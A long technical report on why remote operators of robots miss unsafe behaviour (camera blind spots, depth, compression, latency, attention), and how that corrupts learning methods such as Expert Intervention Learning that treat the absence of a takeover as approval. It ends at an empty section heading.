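# What Remote Operators Cannot See When Judging Robot Behavior

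## How does a robot learn from a remote operator who does not take over?

In remote operation, or teleoperation, a person in one place watches, advises or drives a robot in another through a display and a set of controls. Operators of sidewalk delivery robots, search-and-rescue machines and driverless cars work this way, as do people who teach robot arms to handle objects. In many of these systems, a learned program, called a policy, chooses the robot's actions from its sensor readings, while the operator watches and takes control when something goes wrong, which is called a takeover or intervention.

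Takeovers make good training data because they show where the policy failed and what a competent person did next, but they can be scarce. Much of a supervised session may consist of non-intervention, when the operator is supervising and leaves the policy in control. Some learning methods also use these periods. The reasoning is that a person who saw the robot doing something unacceptable would have stepped in, so whatever the robot did while nobody stepped in must have been acceptable.

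When an operator standing next to the robot does not take over, the learning system can often reasonably treat the robot's behavior as acceptable. A remote operator has only what the cameras, network and screen deliver. If unsafe behavior never appears on the screen, or appears too late, the operator does nothing and the system records the behavior as acceptable, which is a false approval.

### One supervised session, step by step

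*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system in which two people look after twelve robots. A computer on each robot records camera images and posture readings and streams them to a central server. The policy on the server computes a short run of commands, which the server sends back to the robot to execute. Meanwhile, a remote operator with a virtual-reality interface monitors live camera feeds. When a robot receives a takeover signal, its computer discards its unexecuted commands, waits in standby until the operator's control stream synchronizes, and then follows the operator. The log of such an episode contains the policy's control of the robot followed by the operator's.

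Most supervised sessions repeat some version of this cycle. The robot acts, and its sensors record some of the consequences. The system sends some of those recordings over the network to the operator's screen. The operator looks at part of what the screen shows, judges the robot's behavior, and either takes over or leaves the policy in control, by which time the robot is already acting again.

Information is lost at each stage, including the last one. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) built an interface to study operators' attention. It shows two robots at once, each through a ceiling camera, a head camera and a gripper camera, so one operator has six videos to watch. If a robot knocks something over in one video while the operator is watching another, the log will show an operator on duty and no takeover.

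Zhai and colleagues describe a system with an unusual division of labor. The remote operator does the driving, but a second person walks among the robots with a small wireless keyboard and decides when one of them needs a takeover. (A predictive model can also signal that a takeover is needed.) Zhai and colleagues chose this split to save skilled labor. More important for this report, the split also leaves much of the judging to someone who can see the robots directly, which nobody can do in a fully remote arrangement.

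### Driving, supervising and answering

A remote operator can do three rather different jobs, and an absent takeover has a clear meaning in only one of them.

When an operator supervises a robot, the policy acts and the person may replace its control at any moment. Not intervening is therefore a choice, and a learning method can try to learn from it. This signal is absent when the operator drives, because every movement comes from the person. A supervisor can also intervene without using a joystick. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a map, camera feeds and a status panel during simulated tunnel missions, and intervened by placing waypoints for the robot to follow.

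The third job is answering questions. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a driverless car that meets a construction worker directing traffic by hand. The car's software is unlikely to understand the gestures, but a person easily can, so a remote operator interprets them for the car. The same operator might have to drive the car in real time if the automation failed altogether. Between questions, the operator may be helping another vehicle or looking at nothing in particular, so their silence then is not a judgment of how the car behaved.

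In real jobs, an operator may supervise only part of the time. Zhou and colleagues distinguish operators who monitor continuously from those who respond to alerts, and the latter supervise only after an alert arrives. A training log that records "no takeover" but not whether anybody was watching mixes unwatched behavior with behavior that an operator watched without taking over.

### What an operator must know in order to step in

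Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is going on around a task. Mica Endsley's standard account, summarized in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), has three levels. Perception is detecting the relevant elements and their status, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is anticipating what they will do next. For remote work, *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) describes projection as anticipating what may happen after the next command.

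To take over in time from a robot arm carrying a full mug towards a shelf, an operator usually has to see that the mug is tilting (perception), realize that the tilt will spill the coffee (comprehension), and foresee that the next movement will tilt it further (projection). Each level depends on the one before it, so an operator who never sees the tilt can't realize what it will do or foresee that it will get worse. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* notes that perception failures, such as not looking, are the kind most often cited in documentation of ordinary road crashes, where the driver has a full view through the windscreen.

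Researchers can measure situation awareness fairly directly. In one established technique, they freeze the task, blank the display and ask the operator what was happening, what it meant and what was about to happen. A takeover log doesn't include these answers, so an operator who saw the tilt and judged it harmless looks the same in the log as one who never saw it.

### Learning only from the takeovers

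The simplest way to train a policy from human driving, called behavioral cloning, is to record a person doing the task and fit the policy to their actions. Its known weakness is that small errors carry the robot into situations the person never demonstrated, where the policy makes more errors, and the errors compound. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by letting the policy reach the situations its mistakes lead to, while an expert supplies the correct action for each one. In its original form, a weighted coin toss at every time step decides whether the robot executes the expert's action or the policy's. People find this hard to work with because the controls seem to lag, so they overcorrect and the data gets worse.

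*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) has the person, not the robot, decide when control changes hands. "HG" stands for human-gated, and human-gated learning has since become the general name for this kind of training. The policy drives until the expert observes that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety, and returns control. Kelly and colleagues write this as a gate, g(x), which equals 1 when the state x lies outside a "permitted set" of safe states and 0 otherwise. The expert acts when g(x) = 1 and the policy acts when g(x) = 0.

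HG-DAgger adds only the steps where the expert is in control (g(x) = 1) to the training data, so non-intervention is not used as evidence about the robot's behavior when training the policy. If the expert overlooks a hazard, the policy may miss a useful example, but no false one is added.

In Kelly and colleagues' own simulated test, a car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, and HG-DAgger learned faster and more stably than both DAgger and behavioral cloning, as measured by rates of collision and road departure. Overlooked hazards still affect how the method sets its threshold for danger. It bases that threshold on how strongly an ensemble of networks disagrees at each takeover, so a hazard that prompts no takeover adds nothing to the record. Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote that the method does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly identify unsafe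 situations and react to them, which plausibly describes much of remote operation.

### Learning from the silence as well

Discarding every step in which the policy was in control wastes data and can distort what the policy learns. A policy trained only on rescues learns how to recover, but may not learn how to avoid needing a rescue. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the whole trajectory, and *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) extended the work. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), is the clearest statement of the idea that not taking over means approval.

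EIL starts from a model of how the expert behaves. The expert regards some region G of state-action pairs as good enough, where a state s is the robot's situation and an action a is what it does there. While the robot stays in G, the expert does not intervene, even if the expert would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves G, the expert takes over and brings it back.

If people really behave like this, the timing of a takeover reveals where the boundary of G lies. EIL uses it to sort the steps of an episode under three labels. The early part of the policy's run counts as good enough, because nobody objected. The last part before the takeover counts as bad, because it led to the takeover. The steps under human control count as intervention steps, which the policy should imitate. (The labels can overlap. If the expert takes over in an already bad situation, EIL can mark the first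 moments of the recovery as bad too.)

The labels then shape a cost function Q(s,a), which assigns a number to each action in each state. The policy always picks the action with the lowest cost. Training imposes these conditions:

- Q(s,a) ≤ B for every pair with the label good enough;
- Q(s,a) > B for every pair with the label bad;
- for every intervention step, a lower cost for the expert's action than for any alternative.

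B is a threshold between acceptable and bad. Its exact value does not matter, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. The policy controls the robot for the first 80 steps, then the operator takes over and drives for the remaining 20. Suppose also that the designers treat the last 10 policy steps before a takeover as bad.

| Steps | In control | Label | Condition on the cost function |
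|---|---|---|---|
| 1–70 | Policy | Good enough | Q(s,a) ≤ B |
| 71–80 | Policy | Bad | Q(s,a) > B |
| 81–100 | Operator | Intervention | The operator's action costs less than any alternative |

EIL turns each condition into a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. With B = 0, if the cost function gives step 30 a value of 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 and training pushes the value down. If it gives step 75 a value of −0.3, the penalty is 0.3 and training pushes the value up. A step that satisfies its condition adds no penalty.

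The designer chooses how many steps before a correction count as bad. In tests with a one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues used the last 15 steps, because the car planned 15 steps ahead, about three meters, and that was usually much longer than the expert's reaction time. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) adapts a speed-control function to people in a driving simulator. It sets the limit by time instead, extending each correction backwards by at most the distance the car covers in three seconds. With either method, if an error begins before the steps counted as bad, its early part is counted as good.

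The extra labels seem to help. With a human expert and the physical car, EIL learned to take a sharp right turn without collisions from 311 steps of expert control. HG-DAgger needed only 223, but its final policy weaved jerkily because most of its data consisted of abrupt recoveries. On Spencer and colleagues' measure of jerkiness, EIL scored 0.0135 and HG-DAgger 0.0217. Behavioral cloning had still not learned the turn after 1,680 steps. The information in an operator's silence therefore seems worth using, at least when the operator can see what the car is doing.

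### The state the rule uses and the picture the operator gets

If the robot in the 100-step episode is an arm placing mugs on a rack, its elbow might scrape a glass at step 40 that is outside every camera's view, so nothing changes on the operator's screen. At step 80 the operator takes over for an unrelated problem, a mug that is visibly slipping. EIL labels step 40 as good enough. Training then pushes the cost of the scraping movement to the acceptable side of B, and probably does the same for other movements that share its features. HG-DAgger would have discarded step 40.

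The problem is that membership in G depends on the true state s, which includes the elbow and the glass. The rule that the expert takes over "as soon as" the robot leaves G assumes that the expert can tell when this happens. In EIL's simulated driving tests, the artificial expert could tell by design, because it scored each action with the same kind of cost function as the learner and from the same features, including the distance to the nearest obstacle.

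Kelly and colleagues distinguish the state from what an agent observes of it, but only for the robot. In their notation, the expert has the full state x, while the policy receives an observation o = O(x), which may leave things out. A remote operator also needs an observation function, O_H (H for human), where O_H(x) is what the operator receives on the display and through the controls. The operator then judges the robot under partial observability, with only part of the information about what happened.

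Suppose two episodes produce exactly the same sequence of pictures, but the gripper holds the glass gently in the first and is about to crack it in the second. Only the first state-action pair lies in G. An operator who sees only the pictures has no basis for treating the two differently, and if the operator stays out of both, EIL labels both as in G. Skill and attention cannot fix this mistake, as they might an ordinary human error, because the difference never reached the operator. More data of the same kind would not average the mistake away either, since every further episode with those pictures is likely to get the same wrong label.

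A period without intervention suggests only that nothing on the display had yet persuaded the operator to act, which is a weaker claim than that the robot was in the good region G. Even that overstates the evidence, since people do not take over the instant they notice a problem. The eight people in the experiments of *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled, which is easy to see on a screen. A robot that damages something while making good progress gives no such signal. In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues found that novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Each person could intervene only once per mission, which may have encouraged waiting, and only five participants counted as experienced. Still, the pattern fits poorly with a rule in which the expert acts as soon as the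 robot leaves G.

### Is anybody still relying on this?

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, October 2026) builds directly on Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) but drops the assumption that the expert responds instantly. In the paper's model, the expert assigns an internal cost to each state and action, adds up these costs over a window of recent steps, and takes over once the total exceeds a tolerance. A distracted or trusting expert has a higher tolerance and so steps in later. After each takeover, the human expert rates how late it came on a four-point scale.

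Even with this change, the method still treats a segment without a takeover as one whose total cost stayed below the expert's tolerance at the time. It trains the cost function to assign that segment a lower cost than segments that provoked a takeover at the same or a higher tolerance. The expert's internal cost is again modeled as a function of the true state. Zhu and colleagues report that on several occasions their human experts did not react in time, and that on others they saw the simulated car drifting into a mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. An expert can report that kind of delay afterwards, but cannot rate how late the response was without having seen the mistake.

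An emergency stop is an even simpler signal. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give a step a reward of −1 if the supervisor pressed the stop button and 0 if not. They object to earlier methods because avoiding stops may not be the same as doing the task, a problem that would remain even if the supervisor saw everything. In their example, the supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground, so a policy can avoid every stop by never coming down.

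Other recent systems treat the absence of a takeover as evidence of good behavior for some purposes only. Zhai and colleagues use images from normal autonomous running as "no takeover needed" examples for the model that predicts takeovers. Before using such running to train the policy, they have a separate model remove the idle stretches and the ones that lead to failure. This is a sensible precaution against operators who miss things on the screen. But that model also works mainly from video, so an event that no camera captured could get past both the operators and the filter. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) uses the other half of EIL's scheme, treating the steps just before a takeover as evidence of what went wrong.

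### Four ways for a cue to go missing

An available cue is evidence of unsafe behavior that reaches the operator's display or controls early enough to act on. We can fairly say an operator approved of a behavior only if a cue was available, and remote operation can remove the cue in four ways.

The operator may not see a cue because the camera points elsewhere or because of occlusion, where an object, a load or the robot's own body blocks the line of sight. The cue may also arrive too late. Latency, the time signals take to travel between robot and operator, adds to the operator's reaction time, the time it takes to notice, decide and act once the cue is on the screen. The operator may also lack a sense of touch, since a camera can show a gripper closed around a glass without showing how hard it is squeezing.

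The fourth gap is internal state, meaning anything inside the robot that affects its behavior and does not show from outside, such as a planned movement, a faulty sensor or an overloaded motor. Here the policy can have information that the operator lacks, which reverses the usual assumption. Kelly and colleagues, for example, supposed that the human expert has information that the policy lacks. In the twelve-robot system, the policy receives readings of the robot's own posture along with the camera images, while the remote operator's console, as Zhai and colleagues describe it, shows camera feeds.

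## What do the operator's cameras leave out?

Remote operators can easily overlook what the cameras leave out, because the video looks complete. If the robot's elbow is out of frame, for example, nothing on the screen marks where it would be. A person standing next to the robot can turn their head, lean over to see behind a box, and judge distance with two eyes. A remote operator can do these things only as far as the cameras and display allow.

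In most experiments on what cameras hide, people drove the robot themselves instead of supervising a policy. A driver knows what command they just gave, so if the picture doesn't change, they can infer that the robot is stuck. A supervisor may not know what the policy commanded and can miss that clue. But a supervisor doesn't have to steer, so they can watch the cameras more closely. The driving experiments are therefore good evidence of what cameras hide, but weaker evidence of how often a supervisor would miss it.

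### A view through a keyhole

On many mobile robots, the operator's only view comes from a camera at the front. *Human-Robot Interaction*, a summary by Sándor, Cross and Chang of work at NASA, calls the resulting narrow view the keyhole effect and links it to more collisions, slower driving and missed features of the surroundings. The operator may not see the robot back into a person or catch a door frame with its rear end as it turns.

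Operators know that the camera's view is limited, but not whether anything dangerous lies just outside it. If the camera can turn, they can check, but they must briefly stop watching the path ahead.

Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, tried to show operators more of the robot's surroundings without adding a camera. The usual display of the time put the video and a map from the robot's range sensors in separate windows, and the operator had to work out how they fitted together. Nielsen and colleagues combined them into one three-dimensional scene, with the mapped obstacles drawn as solid shapes around a model of the robot and the live video on a panel facing the same way as the camera. The operator saw the scene from just above and behind the robot, so obstacles beside and behind it could appear even when the camera pointed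 elsewhere.

The combined scene led to far fewer collisions in several driving tasks:

| Task | People | Collisions, separate windows | Collisions, combined scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated robot | 32, using both displays | 237 in total | 30 in total |
| Follow a set route, real robot | 8, using both displays | 83 in total | 6 in total |
| Map a room, simulated robot | 30 per display | 14.9 per person | 5.1 per person |
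| Search side corridors, simulated robot, fixed camera | 44 per display | 11.1 per person | 4.1 per person |
| Search side corridors, simulated robot, movable camera | 44 per display | 6.0 per person | 0.6 per person |

The averages for the mapping task make both displays look better than they were, because they include only the people who finished. Many of the others drove the robot into a wall and could not get it out. Of the 30 people who used each display, 17 failed to finish with separate windows and 9 failed to finish with the combined scene.

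In that task, both displays showed the same video, map and robot position. So at least some of the extra collisions probably happened while useful information was on the screen, but in a form that operators did not piece together in time. We can't assume that an operator understood a cue just because it was on the display.

A combined scene also has blind spots. Nielsen and colleagues tested it only in flat environments, and their software drew obstacles at a height the designers chose rather than one the robot measured. A shelf jutting out above the range sensors' reach could be missing from the scene. The operator would have little reason to suspect this, because the reconstruction looks just as complete without the shelf.

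### Judging distance from a flat picture

An ordinary video image does not record depth directly. If a camera points along a robot's forearm, a gripper that is touching a wine glass can look much the same as one that is still five centimeters short of it. The arm can push the glass off a shelf while appearing to stop in front of it. In one simulation, people approved a gripper's behavior because it appeared to grasp an object when it had not.

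Operators who know that video shows depth poorly may still misjudge a particular distance, because a flat picture gives a fairly definite impression of how far away things are.

Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, studied robots in mock disaster sites at the 2003 RoboCup competition in Padua. They concluded that judging the steepness of a ramp from video alone takes a lot of mental effort, because the operator must rely on subtle cues. One team's operator got his robot through extremely tight spaces by pointing a movable camera at its front wheels and comparing them with the obstacles around them. This technique helps recover a sense of scale, but the operator has to think of it, and using it takes attention.

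In *Perception-Motion Coupling in Active Telepresence*, Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li studied camera views without a robot. Volunteers wearing a virtual-reality headset and thick gloves stacked plastic cups into a pyramid. They saw only video from cameras on their own head, torso and hands, plus one standing nearby. Because they used their own hands, clumsy robot controls could not explain any difficulty. Lin and colleagues noticed that people used what little they could feel to make up for the lost depth and narrow view. Someone watching a policy move an arm usually can't use touch this way.

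### When the load blocks the view

*TriPilot-FF* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for driving a two-armed robot on a mobile base. In one test, BlindCarry, the robot has to carry a bulky box through clutter. The box blocks the head camera's view of nearby obstacles, and the two wrist cameras mainly show the grasp and the surface of the box, so the operator can't see what the robot is about to hit.

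To fill the gap, Li and colleagues use a motorized foot pedal, which the operator uses to steer the robot's base, and a lidar, a sensor on the base that measures distances with laser light. The lidar measures the free distance r in the direction the operator commands. When that direction leads toward a nearby obstacle, the pedal pushes back with strength k|∂φ/∂r|, where φ is a "repulsive potential" assigned to each distance and k scales the push. The operator can still keep driving toward the obstacle.

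With this feedback, operators completed BlindCarry every time, without a collision, in about 131 seconds. When Li and colleagues switched off the pedal feedback, success fell to 55%, collisions rose to an average of one, and the time rose to 150 seconds. In a second task, taking a long bar through a narrow doorway, removing the feedback cut success from 100% to 75% and raised the time from 16 to 48 seconds.

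The work also felt easier with pedal feedback. In a study with 14 people, the score for BlindCarry on a standard workload questionnaire was 30.7 with the full system and 58.7 without pedal feedback. Li and colleagues caution that the cues in their system interact, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of each one. Still, it seems clear that the hidden obstacles mattered a lot and that operators could not make up for them just by being careful.

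The pedal would help a supervisor much less. It resists the direction the operator is commanding, so a supervisor watching a policy drive, with no foot on the pedal, feels nothing. Because the lidar measures clearance around the base, it might also miss a lampshade at the height of the box.

An object that the robot is dragging outside the picture is harder for the operator to notice than a box that fills it. At RoboCup, Scholtz and colleagues saw obstacles get stuck in robots' mechanisms. The robots could sometimes still move, and could then hit walls or victims with the attached obstacles. Scholtz and colleagues recommended giving operators a way to inspect the robot's body.

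### Small, dark and compressed pictures

Video also has to be small enough to send over the network. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation*, Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026) had people guide a four-legged robot through a maze with foam walls. The robot's stereo cameras captured frames of 2560 by 720 pixels. Software shrank these to 960 by 540, compressed them as JPEGs at quality 70, and sent 15 a second. At its top speed of half a meter per second, the robot moved about three centimeters between frames.

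Shrinking images and compressing them as JPEGs both save data by discarding fine detail. These settings seem reasonable for a maze, but a thin cable across the floor or a hairline crack in a glass may not show up in the image. The robot could then trip over the cable or squeeze the cracked glass without the operator seeing any warning.

This is perhaps the hardest visual loss for an operator to detect, because a clean picture that leaves out a cable on the floor looks like a picture of a clear floor. A dark or blocked view is obvious, and so is a picture broken up by wireless interference, which Scholtz and colleagues saw many times at RoboCup.

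### More cameras, same attention

Rea and Seo point out in *Still Not Solved*, a 2022 review, that adding cameras and other sensors does not always help, because people can attend to only so much at once. Some expert teams assign several specialists to a single robot and still find basic collision avoidance difficult.

Nielsen and colleagues found that adding a view can even hurt an operator's performance. In a simulated maze, 24 people using separate windows finished fastest with the map alone, and adding video slowed them down. In the corridors of a real building, another 21 people were much slower with the map alone than with the video alone, and no faster with both than with just the video. They suggest that sources in separate windows "compete" for the operator's attention. When the map and video were combined in one scene, adding video did no harm in simulation, and people in the real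 building did better with both sources than with either alone.

A movable camera also takes attention to operate. In the corridor search, people with separate windows typically stopped at each junction, turned the camera to look down the side corridor, recentered it and drove on. They had fewer collisions on average than people with a fixed camera, but took just as long. Many novices found it so hard to steer the robot and the camera at the same time that the experiment by Nielsen and colleagues sometimes seemed to measure thumb dexterity. Lin and colleagues say that operators who are busy handling objects often neglect their cameras to avoid the extra mental work.

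Better controls can reduce this problem. Zaman and colleagues gave 17 people a fixed camera and a movable one, which they aimed either with a joystick or by turning their heads. With head control, people finished sooner, switched between cameras less often and reported a lower workload, and the robot had less contact with the walls. People found and photographed nearly all the marked symbols on the walls under every condition, so finding the symbols evidently didn't guarantee that the robot was keeping clear of the walls.

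Another option is to warn operators through touch. *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026) describes a system that signals the direction of nearby obstacles with touch cues, so operators no longer have to keep scanning the edges of the video. Operators drove 23% faster with the cues, probably because they felt safe at higher speeds in narrow corridors. The extra speed is useful if the sensors catch every obstacle, but if they miss one, a more confident operator will drive the robot into it faster.

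Sometimes the operator already has the necessary information. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), one experienced operator took manual control in 20 trials, and one trial failed. The study concludes that keeping the robot from hitting itself depends on how well the operator uses the robot state on the screen, and that training would probably help more than extra feedback. Because only one operator took part, these conclusions are closer to an informed opinion than a finding.

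### Two displays for eight rescue experts

Different displays may also improve different kinds of awareness. In *LASSOing HRI*, a 2000s study by Drury, Keyes and Yanco of MITRE and the University of Massachusetts Lowell, eight people with search-and-rescue experience each drove two robots through a test arena. One robot's display centered on a three-dimensional map and the other's on video. Participants had 25 minutes with each robot to find as many victims as possible, and they thought aloud as they searched.

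The researchers sorted the operators' remarks by whether they showed good or poor awareness of the robot's location, activities (such as whether it was making progress), surroundings (mainly obstacles), and status (such as battery level or operating mode). They recorded 100 remarks with the map display and 92 with the video display. Some remarks counted in more than one category.

| Awareness of | Good, with map | Good, with video | Poor, with map | Poor, with video |
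|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | 12% | 29% | 21% | 24% |
| Activities | 6% | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| Location | 15% | 14% | 18% | 14% |
| Status | 2% | 1% | 6% | 10% |

Drury and colleagues conclude that the map was better for location and status, and the video for activities and surroundings. The evidence for the video is stronger. Its advantage for activities was statistically significant, and people could tell whether the robot was stuck by watching whether the scene moved. Its advantage for surroundings was large but not statistically significant. The map display drew only two remarks that showed good awareness of status, against one for the video, and it also drew more remarks that showed poor awareness of location.

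The map and video robots also differed in equipment. Only the video robot had lights and a rear camera, and its operators bumped the rear into things less often. On the map display, the blocks that represented obstacles sometimes covered the video. Operators did not always trust these blocks because they had seen the robot drive "through" some of them.

### Collisions that operators did not notice

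Collision counts record how often a robot hit something, but not whether the operator noticed. To find the collisions that went unnoticed, researchers need a record of what the operator believed at the time, and such records are rare.

In Drury and colleagues' study, 21 of the 100 remarks operators made with the map display and 22 of the 92 they made with the video display revealed poor awareness of the robot's surroundings. One operator drove the robot up a pole attached to a platform and, when the experimenters stopped it, asked, "What did I do? Crash him?" Another could not turn right because of an obstacle and said, "I don't see where I'm in contact with anything". These remarks are a partial record and don't give the number of collisions, because an operator who scraped a wall without noticing might well have said nothing about it.

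Scholtz and colleagues compared video of the arena with video of the operators' screens in 12 runs by RoboCup's top three teams. They found just over 50 "critical incidents" with bad outcomes, meaning situations in which the robot could have damaged itself, a victim or its surroundings. In 26 of these an obstacle hindered or trapped the robot, in 15 it slid, slipped or bumped into something, and in 12 the robot was in a bad state, such as lying on its side. The researchers attributed every incident to the operator not understanding the robot's situation well enough. The count may include trouble that operators noticed, since they could realize that the robot was stuck without knowing why.

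The two people who coded these recordings also missed incidents that the other found, and only 71% of the total appeared on both lists. An operator working live with only the screen would probably miss more, because the coders had footage of both the arena and the screens and did not have to drive the robot.

A more recent experiment, in *Safe Bimanual Teleoperation with Language-Guided Collision Avoidance* (2025), tested what operators' commands would have done without protection. Five people used a two-armed robot with automatic collision avoidance to move objects around in narrow, cluttered spaces, and there were no collisions. When the researchers replayed the recorded commands with the avoidance switched off, the robot collided in four of the five trials. People may have steered less carefully because they had protection, and nobody can react to a coming collision during a replay. Even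 so, an operator can evidently finish a task without a collision while giving commands that would have caused one without the avoidance.

### What the operator of a home robot sees

A company that makes home robots may have reasons to show its operators less. The best-documented case is NEO, a humanoid from the robotics company 1X. It was on sale for about $20,000 in October 2026, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that owners have to give a 1X employee access to the robot's body and cameras for harder chores such as vacuuming. The employee also hears through the robot's microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Sound could help with safety, since some of the RoboCup operators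 noticed trouble when they heard the motors revving.

1X also offers privacy filters, but press accounts differ on how much they conceal. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports a promise to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video, while The Jerusalem Post reports that the system can blur whole figures so that the operator cannot see them. Either filter might hide a look of pain or alarm. Blurring the whole figure might also hide a child's hand in a drawer that the robot is about to close, although an operator who sees the blur would know that something is there.

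Owners can also declare parts of the home off limits, which reduces what the operator sees but keeps the robot from breaking anything there. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes privacy as a sliding scale, where the robot can work better the more data owners share.

An older experiment suggests that obscuring an operator's view to protect privacy need not make a robot much harder to operate. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) had 18 people use a robot to move three objects from a table into a box. In one condition, a filter averaged the colors of similar neighboring pixels and then rotated the hues so that red, for example, became blue-green. Operators could make out shapes but not labels or text. They placed about as many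 objects in the box as people with a clear view did, and rated the filtered view only slightly harder to use.

Butler and colleagues did not measure whether the filter led to more accidental damage, and success at filling a box is a poor measure of damage. A small crack or spill could disappear into the average color around it. The operators also had a three-dimensional view of the table, but the filter deleted every point that did not belong to an object on the table. The deletions left no mark, so an operator relying on that view would not know anything was missing.

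## What does transmission delay keep the operator from catching?

An operator may be unable to prevent an event that happens in full view of the camera, because the screen always shows a moment that has already passed. How much this matters depends mainly on the length of the delay and the robot's speed.

### Where half a second goes

The network can be a surprisingly small part of the delay. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delay in a research car parked in Luxembourg, which an operator steered from a nearby building over commercial mobile networks. When the operator turned the wheel, the car's own steering wheel followed, which switched on a light in front of the car's camera. A sensor on the operator's screen then detected the light in the video. On a 5G network, the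 whole loop took about 499 milliseconds (ms) on average:

| Stage | Video to the operator | Steering command to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the image or the wheel movement | 120 ms | 5 ms |
| Processing before sending | 39 ms | 10 ms |
| Network | 15 ms | 10 ms |
| Processing on arrival | 11 ms | 10 ms |
| Displaying the image or turning the car's wheel | 8 ms | 270 ms |

In the processing stages, software encodes the video, compressing it for the network, and then decodes it. Provost and colleagues estimated the two largest figures, for the camera and the car's steering, by subtracting the stages they could measure from the total.

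The total network delay was only about 25 ms, so a faster network would barely have helped this car. A moving car with a weaker signal might have a longer delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), an earlier evaluation of the same car, found that the steering could take up to 750 ms to respond to a command, and judged the car safe only below 20 km/h.

These figures leave out the operator's reaction time, which is often the longest delay of all.

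### An arm moving at half a meter per second

Suppose a robot arm is moving toward a glass at 0.5 meters per second. The video takes 150 ms to reach the screen, the operator takes 700 ms to notice the danger, decide and act, and the command takes 100 ms to reach the arm and take effect. Before the correction acts, the arm travels:

0.5 m/s × (0.150 s + 0.700 s + 0.100 s) = 0.475 m

The arm would travel 0.475 m before it started to brake, 0.125 m because of the link delay and 0.35 m because of the operator's reaction time. It would then need some further distance to stop.

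The operator can therefore prevent the collision only if the danger is visible while the arm is at least 47.5 cm away. Someone standing next to the arm, with equally fast reactions and a stop button that works instantly, would need only 35 cm. If the glass comes into view when the arm is 40 cm away, only the person in the room can save it.

Some contacts happen without warning, so the operator can react only to the contact itself. The first image of it appears 150 ms after the contact, the operator acts at 850 ms, and the command takes effect at 950 ms.

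| Contact | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The fingers clip a glass | 0.1 s | The contact is over before it appears on the screen |
| The forearm drags a plate | 0.5 s | The operator sees it while it is happening, but it ends before they can act |
| The gripper presses on a lid | 0.9 s | The operator acts, but the contact ends before the command takes effect |
| The arm pins somebody's hand | 2 s | The command ends the contact after 0.95 s |

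At this speed, any contact in which the arm moves less than 7.5 cm is over before the operator sees it begin. The operator may still see the glass fall and take over afterwards, but if the glass only wobbles, there is nothing left to correct, and a sensible operator might leave the policy in control. Expert Intervention Learning, which treats not taking over as approval, would then label the contact as good enough even though the operator saw and disliked it. Better cameras would not prevent this false approval.

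### Old pictures, late commands and missing frames

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, describe the delays in the two directions with separate equations:

- u_t = π(I_{t−τv})
- x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_{t−τc})

In the first equation, the controller π chooses a command u based on a camera image I that is τv old. In the second, the robot's state x changes in response to a command that is τc old. A human operator can replace π, and their reaction time adds a further delay.

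Because the video arrives late, the operator may approve of a mug that looks level but has already begun to tip. Commands also arrive late, so even one based on a correct judgment may be dangerous by the time it reaches the robot. For example, someone may put a hand under the gripper just after the operator sends a command to lower the arm.

Khalil and Kwon tested both delays with an automatic lane-keeping program that steered a simulated car at 30 km/h using delayed video. As they raised the one-way video delay from 150 to 225 ms, the share of routes the car completed fell from 100% to below 50%, and the car began to swing from side to side. Adding command delay made it fail sooner. Unlike a person, the program didn't compensate for the delay, so these exact limits probably don't apply to human drivers. But the results show that control can break down when the delay grows by less than a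 tenth of a second.

On a real network, the delay also varies and some frames never arrive. Khalil and Kwon left out both effects to isolate that of constant delay, as many laboratory studies do. At 20 frames a second, a contact lasting 0.1 seconds appears in about two frames. If the network loses both, the operator sees only a small jump in the arm's position. Software can smooth the video by holding frames in a buffer, but this adds more delay. Frozen video may be even more misleading, because a stationary robot looks the same in it as in live video.

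### Why the operator's job matters

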